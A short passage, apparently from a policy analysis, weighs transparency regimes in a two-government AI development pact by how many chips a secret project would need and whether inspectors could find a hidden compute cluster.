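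In the table, moving from total to filtered transparency raises the number of chips a secret project needs by about 60%, which is modest compared with what the public would no longer see. Algorithmic security more than triples the number, but requires researchers to live in isolation for as long as the pact lasts. Total transparency would therefore be worthwhile if inspectors could reliably find a hidden cluster of 6,000 chips, but if they could find only clusters of 20,000 or more, it would give a cheater the methods to succeed with a cluster too small to detect. The two governments should find out how well they can count each other's chips before their developers publish the methods, because publication is the one step they could not reverse.
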